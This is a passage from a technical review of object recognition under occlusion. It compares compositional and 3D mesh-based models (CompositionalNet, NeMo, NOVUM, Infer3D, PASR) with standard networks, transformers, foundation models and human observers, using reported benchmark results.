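The journal version has a stronger baseline. After training on unoccluded COCO images, an ordinary ResNeXt scored 88.5 per cent on real occlusion and a CompositionalNet built on it scored 94.8 per cent. When the training images included pasted occluders, they scored 94.1 and 95.0 per cent, and at the hardest level they differed by two images. Kortylewski and colleagues point out that their model, trained without occluded images, did about as well as the best ordinary network trained with them. This saves data, but pasting occluders onto existing images takes little effort.

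They also tested the models on 100 ImageNet classes, not only vehicles, with cut-out objects as occluders. The CompositionalNet averaged 49.7 per cent accuracy, and a ResNeXt trained with blanked-out patches averaged 46.5 per cent. On unoccluded images the CompositionalNet was worse, scoring 94.2 per cent to the ResNeXt's 97.1. With 60–80 per cent of the object hidden, both mostly failed, scoring 16.0 and 10.5 per cent respectively.

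The same paper extends the method to finding objects in larger scenes, where the background can mislead a detector. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, for example, so a detector that relies on the sky may report an aeroplane where there is none. The extended model learns separate maps for the object and its surroundings, and a single number sets how much the surroundings count. The model also combines predictions from the visible parts to locate the corners of the box around the object, so it can estimate the object's full extent when some of it is hidden.

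### Comparison with people

In 2019, people were still much better than neural networks at recognising heavily hidden vehicles. For *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), Hongru Zhu, Tang and colleagues pasted two to four objects over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60–80 per cent of it. They gave 25 people unlimited time to type the name of the object marked by a red box. The networks, trained only on unoccluded images, had to choose among five types of vehicle.

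People scored 93.3 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for VGG-16 and 50.0 and 54.0 per cent for two other standard networks. An earlier parts model from Yuille's group scored 67.0 per cent. It first detected parts from clusters of features, then identified the vehicle from the arrangement of the parts. When the researchers removed information about the parts' positions, its score fell to 58.9 per cent, so the arrangement helped. But the model had also learned from labels for 113 kinds of part, which the standard networks did not have.

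The human score leaves out 5,359 answers that fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If all of these counted as errors, people would have scored about 73 per cent, still above the parts model's 67.0 per cent. That scoring is too harsh, because people, unlike the networks, were not given the categories. The results show that the visible regions usually contained enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that people use explicit parts to do it.

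### Independent tests with newer networks

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative independent test in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* They took images of 23 classes, many of them animals, from videos in which real objects block the view. Every model had trained on ImageNet and then on unoccluded images from the new collection, which is the situation CompositionalNets were designed for. Kassaw and colleagues also tested people on 552 of the images.

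| | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

The CompositionalNet came last at every level of occlusion on the full set of 26,400 test images. On the smaller set, its accuracy fell by 23.9 percentage points as occlusion increased, compared with 20.1 for VGG-16. The best model, Swin-B, is a transformer, a type of network that can use information from other patches of an image when processing each patch. Trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of images, it came within 3 percentage points of human accuracy, although neither Swin-B nor Mixup includes an explicit model of parts or occluders.

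Kassaw and colleagues suggest that the CompositionalNet did badly because their images were more varied than the vehicle datasets. This is plausible, because four maps of expected positions may be enough for a bus but not for a cat, which can curl up, stretch or turn its head. Yuille's group had said the model needed to handle animals and other flexible objects better. Kassaw's team may also have trained it less well than its inventors would have. Even so, the result is strong evidence against a general advantage for this design.

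Transformers still had trouble with objects behind thin lines or grids, such as a fence. Swin-B fell further behind people on these images than when a solid box hid the same amount of the object, by about 9 percentage points at the heaviest occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues think this is because closely spaced bars cover part of nearly every patch that the network processes, whereas a solid box leaves some patches untouched.

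More recent tests have mostly compared newer networks with each other. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions. Transformer versions were about as accurate on fully visible vehicles as convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but did much better when scattered occluders such as grids or rain covered the vehicles. How the networks were trained also made a large difference.

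In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (November 2026), King, Aminoff and Leeds tested standard ImageNet networks and 165 people on 80 images crossed by thick lines. People did slightly worse when the lines matched the colours of the scene than when they were black, scoring 85.5 per cent rather than 87.4. Older convolutional networks did best with scene-coloured lines and worst with black ones. People judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, so their scores are not comparable with the networks', but the opposite trends suggest that the networks handle occluders differently from people.

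King and colleagues also found a limit to training with artificial occluders. They trained a small convolutional network on images partly covered by patches, then tested it on images with patches in colours taken from each picture. Training with black patches raised its accuracy only from 61.6 to 62.3 per cent, while coloured patches raised it to 65.7 per cent. This supports Yuille's concern that a network may learn to cope with the occluders in its training data but not with occlusion in general.

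None of these tests shows that a model with explicit parts would do better than a modern transformer. On vehicles, the two-dimensional CompositionalNet had a clear advantage over older networks, but only a small one over improved versions trained with pasted occluders. It had no advantage in the independent test. Yuille's group has since moved to parts arranged in three dimensions, and Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *NOVUM* that such a model is more robust than both convolutional networks and transformers on partly hidden vehicles.

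## Models with three-dimensional shape and the challenge from very large training sets

A CompositionalNet, the two-dimensional parts model that Kortylewski and colleagues built on a deep network, has four flat maps of part positions per class. Each map is accurate only for a narrow range of views and needs its own training images. Three angles describe an object's orientation relative to the camera: azimuth, elevation and rotation within the picture. Dividing them into steps of 30 degrees gives 12 × 6 × 12 = 864 views, and steps of 10 degrees give 36 × 18 × 36 = 23,328. PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled with the poses of objects, has about 920 training images per class, or roughly one for each of the 864 views.

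### Fitting a mesh to an image

*NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) replaced the maps with a neural mesh model, a three-dimensional surface mesh with a feature vector at each corner point. The model stores the feature vector of a wheel once, and geometry determines where the wheel appears from any angle.

Training requires a mesh and images labelled with the object's position, size and pose. The program projects the mesh onto each image's feature map in the correct pose, which pairs every visible mesh point with a feature vector. It then moves each point's stored vector towards the feature vector paired with that point. It also adjusts the network so that different points on the object have clearly different vectors and the object's vectors differ from those of the background. This contrastive training gives the front and rear tyres of a car different vectors, for example, which helps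 the program work out which way the car is facing.

To estimate the pose of an object in a new image, the program takes these steps:

1. The network computes the image's feature map.
2. The program puts the mesh in a candidate pose and renders the feature vectors that the image should have if that pose is right.
3. At each position that the mesh covers, it compares the image's vector f with the mesh's vector θ and with β, a vector that represents the background. If β is closer, it treats the position as occluded.
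4. It adds up the mismatches, changes the pose slightly in the direction that reduces the total fastest, and returns to step 2.

If the program gives both explanations the same spread and the same prior probability, the total is

loss = Σ_covered min(‖f − θ‖², ‖f − β‖²) + Σ_uncovered ‖f − β‖².

As in a CompositionalNet, matching each position to either the object or the background, whichever fits better, limits the effect of an occluder. Suppose a lamp post hides a car door, and the feature vector at that position has a squared distance of 5 from the door's vector and 1 from the background's. The position then adds only 1, rather than 5, to the loss of the correct pose.

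Older programs of this kind compared pixels. They needed a detailed mesh for every variety of car and often stopped at local minima, as Yuille's eye template did. Features change less than pixels do with colour and exact shape. Wang and colleagues found that the loss was generally smooth with one clear minimum, and that a plain cuboid worked reasonably well in place of a detailed mesh. However, they gave the program the object's centre and size.

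Jesslen and colleagues later compared NeMo with four ordinary networks. NeMo estimated the object's pose to within 10 degrees in 61.0 per cent of ordinary PASCAL3D+ images and 31.8 per cent of images in which the object was partly hidden, while the best ordinary network scored 46.2 and 16.6 per cent. NeMo was barely ahead on OOD-CV, a set of photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings and weather, scoring 21.9 per cent to the best ordinary network's 21.5.

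### Recognising the class as well

NeMo estimates the pose of an object whose class is already known. Using it to classify would mean fitting a pose for every possible class, which is slow. *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) points out that NeMo's features are also poorly suited to classification, because they were not trained to differ between classes.

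That paper was the first version of NOVUM, which uses one network for all classes. Each class has about 1,100 feature vectors, attached to small, soft-edged blobs on the surface of a cuboid. During training, the program pairs an image vector f with the vector C_k of the correct blob and increases the ratio

exp(f · C_k) / (A + B + D).

Here A is the sum of the same exponential over distant blobs on the same object, B is a weighted sum over background vectors, and D, which makes classification possible, is a weighted sum over the blobs of every other class.

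To classify an image, the program finds the best match for each image vector among a class's blobs and the background vectors. It adds up the match scores for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. This takes about a hundredth of a second. The program estimates the pose only after choosing the class, by trying 144 starting poses and refining the best one.

The classification score does not depend on where the blobs are, so shuffling the same feature vectors around the image would not change it. Rules about arrangement, which are half of what defines a compositional model, affect only the training and the pose estimate. Even in training, the exact shape matters little. Replacing the cuboid with a sphere lowered accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects only from 59.2 to 59.0 per cent. Using a single feature vector per class lowered it to 44.0 per cent, so most of the benefit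 seems to come from having many distinct local parts.

The table shows classification accuracy for 12 classes in PASCAL3D+ and 10 in OOD-CV. The corrupted images are PASCAL3D+ images with 12 kinds of artificial damage.

| | Fully visible | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Corrupted | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 78.7% | 51.4% |
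| Swin-T | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 46.2% | 78.9% | 64.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 50.9% | 85.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 49.4% | 87.6% | 59.0% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% | 91.3% | 85.2% |

The lead of 21 percentage points on OOD-CV is the most impressive result, because those images are real photographs that differ from the training set in several ways. The occlusion results are harder to interpret because Jesslen and colleagues trained the ordinary networks on shifted, rotated and flipped images but not on images with pasted occluders. Training with pasted occluders had previously removed most of the CompositionalNet's lead over ResNeXt.

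NOVUM also needs a pose label for every training image, and its cuboids cannot change shape. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis by Synthesis* (2024) addresses the second limitation by fitting both the object's shape and its pose to the image.

### From 12 classes to 188

Contrastive training needs much more computation as classes are added. With Y classes of K points each, comparing every point with every point of the other classes takes Y × (Y − 1) × K² comparisons. At 1,100 points per class, going from 10 classes to 188, about a 19-fold increase, raises the number of comparisons about 390-fold, from 109 million to 42.5 billion.

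Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling 3D Compositional Models for Robust Classification and Pose Estimation*, reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. They compared each point with only a small sample of points from each other class. A sample of 32 was enough, which in this example would cut 42.5 billion comparisons to 1.2 billion. The number would still grow with the square of the number of classes, because every class is still compared with every other. To address this, their program also measures which classes the model confuses, drops comparisons between classes that it rarely confuses, and gives more weight to the most confused ones. If each class were compared with only 10 others, the example would need about 66 million comparisons, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of classes.

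The classes the model confused most often were mainly similar objects. It labelled 55 per cent of jars as pots and 38 per cent of bookshelves as cabinets. It also labelled 32 per cent of washing machines as "washers", which is arguably a fault in the labels.

The images came from *ImageNet3D* (2024), a dataset of everyday objects with pose labels. The supplement to *Scaling 3D Compositional Models for Robust Classification and Pose Estimation* reports these results for all 188 classes:

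| | Ordinary images | Occluded | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 88.2% | 38.8% | 57.9% |
| Correct pose | 57.6% | 29.5% | 45.7% |

Another table in the supplement gives 93.5 per cent for classification on ordinary images, with the same 57.6 per cent for pose. The supplement does not explain the difference. The table also gives results for each part of the training on its own. Comparing points only within a class gave 17.8 per cent for classification and 56.7 per cent for pose, while comparing them only between classes gave 90.1 per cent for classification and 1.3 per cent for pose.

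Yuan and colleagues report that their model outperformed both standard deep networks and earlier neural mesh models, and was more robust to occlusion, weather and synthetic images. But it still lost more than half its accuracy under occlusion. It misclassified more than 6 in 10 occluded objects and got the pose right for fewer than a third. Some of those objects may have been unrecognisable to people too, but a loss that large means the model has not solved the problem Yuille set out to solve.

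### How much data is enough

Yuille and Kersten describe a rival route: foundation models, networks that researchers train on very large, broad datasets and then reuse for many tasks. They list three ways of getting enough data:

- **Unlabelled images.** Networks such as DINOv2 learn general-purpose features from enormous numbers of images without labels. Yuille himself was an author of iBOT, an earlier method of this kind.
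- **Labels that a network proposes.** For Segment Anything, which finds the outlines of objects, a network labelled new images, people corrected the labels, and the network trained again on the result.
- **Simulated images.** Depth Anything, which estimates distances from a single photograph, learned partly from computer graphics.

Yuille and Kersten take these models to suggest that some tasks have a "critical size" of dataset, above which networks work on almost all real images. They reason from Bayesian decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. The best interpretation of an image depends only on P(S | I), the probability of each scene given the image. If a network can learn this probability directly from examples, there is no need to model P(I | S) and P(S), which analysis by synthesis combines.

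This is a large concession from Yuille, because it covers outlining objects and estimating depth in arbitrary photographs, which are much less constrained than the medical scans he and Liu had exempted from their argument. It also supports the objection that a learner may need far fewer examples than the 10^39 possible images.

Yuille and Kersten also see some of the strengths of grammars in transformers. A transformer can link distant parts of an image in ways that depend on the image's content, and it can partly separate an object from its background even when it was trained only to name objects. They add that transformers are simpler to implement than grammars. If they are right, there is less reason to build a grammar by hand.

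They still see a role for explicit models when data are scarce, and cite a 2003 Bayesian edge detector that could be adapted easily from pictures of house interiors to those of the countryside. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even networks pretrained on large datasets, including DINO and CLIP, handle unfamiliar combinations better than chance but imperfectly, and argues for more diverse training data.

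### Learning the hidden side of objects

Occlusion is central to Yuille's argument, and *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it through training data. The model, from Meta, takes a photograph and the outline of an object's visible region, and predicts the object's complete shape, including the hidden side, along with its texture and position.

Few photographs come with accurate three-dimensional models, so the researchers trained the network in stages. It first learned from pictures of 2.7 million computer models of objects, each drawn from 24 viewpoints. It then trained on 61 million images made by pasting such objects into real photographs, often with something in front of them. Finally, it learned from almost a million real photographs. For these, people chose the best of several shapes generated by existing models, and professional artists modelled some of the hardest objects.

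On 1,000 real images with shapes made by artists, the predicted and true shapes overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the best earlier system. People preferred the new system's reconstructions by at least 5 to 1. The overlap was 0.12 after the first stage and 0.17 after training on the pasted scenes, so each kind of data helped. An overlap of 0.23 is still low, although nobody could consistently score 1, because the hidden side of an object has to be partly guessed.

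SAM 3D learns P(S | I) directly, as Yuille and Kersten's argument suggests a network can. It has no dictionary of parts, but Chen and colleagues explain its success on unfamiliar objects in Yuille's terms, since a new object "is made up of parts seen before". Its output is also an explicit three-dimensional scene made of separate objects. Analysis by synthesis was still useful as a final step. Adjusting an object's predicted position so that its rendering matched the photograph improved the result.

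### Searching for an explanation of unusual views

Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Infer3D*, tested whether analysis by synthesis better handles views missing from the training data. Their program combines a generator that produces ordinary pictures of an object, a network that turns each picture into a three-dimensional model, and a renderer that draws the model from any camera position. The program searches for the generator settings and camera position that best reproduce a given photograph. It starts with 600 guesses and gradually discards the worst until five remain.

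In one test, the training images showed objects from camera heights within 15 degrees of level, and the test images showed them at random rotations. The table compares Infer3D with Splatter Image, a network that predicts the shape in a single pass. The scores, in decibels, measure how closely the reconstruction matches the object when drawn from new angles. A score 3 decibels higher means half the squared error.

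| | Familiar views | Random rotations | Random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splatter Image | 24.27 | 18.12 | 14.27 |
| Infer3D | 21.61 | 20.67 | 16.30 |

Infer3D was worse on familiar views and better on unfamiliar ones, as Yuille would predict. It also did better on real photographs of fire hydrants and vases taken from unusual angles, but in those tests the search used the true distances to the object. Without them, its lead on the hydrants was smaller, 17.45 decibels to 15.73.

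A test on real cars shows how much the two approaches can overlap. Kiruga and colleagues trained the generator only on synthetic cars and compared images by their DINOv2 features. Infer3D's average shape error was 0.131, and Splatter Image's was 0.219. When the researchers gave Splatter Image DINOv2 features and depth estimates from a foundation model, its error fell to 0.152, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. But LGM, a network trained on a much larger synthetic collection, had an error of 0.405, so more data alone did not guarantee accuracy.

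The search takes about 2.8 minutes per image. The tests also cover few kinds of object and deliberately restrict the training views. They show that searching helps when the training data lack some viewpoints, but someone able to render those viewpoints could add them to the data instead. The main comparisons do not include SAM 3D.

Yuille's own group has begun to combine the two routes. In *PASR*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to attach features from the foundation model DINOv3 to points on three-dimensional shapes. Given a photograph, the program searches a database for the shape and pose that best reproduce the photograph's features. On PASCAL3D+ images it found the right shape 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the best earlier method. The lead was larger when 20–40 per cent of the object was hidden, at 63.1 per cent to 54.8. Without the final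 adjustment of the pose, it would have scored 55.7 per cent on these partly hidden objects, so nearly all of that lead came from this analysis-by-synthesis step.

### Understandable failures and guarantees

Yuille and Kersten conjecture that the Bayesian approach "will be necessary to achieve responsible AI", meaning systems that people can control, with understandable failures and performance guarantees. They say models combining vision and language perform "amazingly well" but are black boxes whose failures are hard to interpret. A Bayesian system, by contrast, can check an interpretation by synthesising the image and can use explicit models of objects and their interactions. They add that this fits theories of how children learn. These are reasons to expect a Bayesian system to be easier to inspect, but Yuille and Kersten offer no experiment showing that it is necessary.

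Infer3D provides some evidence for part of the conjecture. If its first attempt reproduces a photograph badly, the photograph is probably unlike the training data. The quality of that first reproduction separated ordinary from unusual images of hydrants with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program can use the fast network for ordinary images and run the slow search only on the rest. When 10 per cent of the images were unusual, this combination was more accurate than either method alone and took 19 seconds per image on average. Kiruga and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an image as unusual using a few examples of the same kind of unusual image, so the result doesn't show how well that threshold would work for an unforeseen problem.

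A guarantee is much harder to provide, because a Bayesian model's probabilities are only as reliable as its assumptions. NeMo, for example, multiplies the probabilities at different positions as if they were independent, although neighbouring feature vectors depend on overlapping regions of the image. Its probabilities are therefore likely to be overconfident, even when its top-ranked answer is right.

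Explicit parts do not always make failures easy to explain either. Yuan and colleagues noticed that their model had trouble with long, thin objects such as combs, forks and pens, which can look the same from opposite directions. This plausibly explains some pose errors, but leaving out the ten classes concerned raised pose accuracy on ordinary images only from 57.6 to 59.3 per cent, so most of the errors had other causes.
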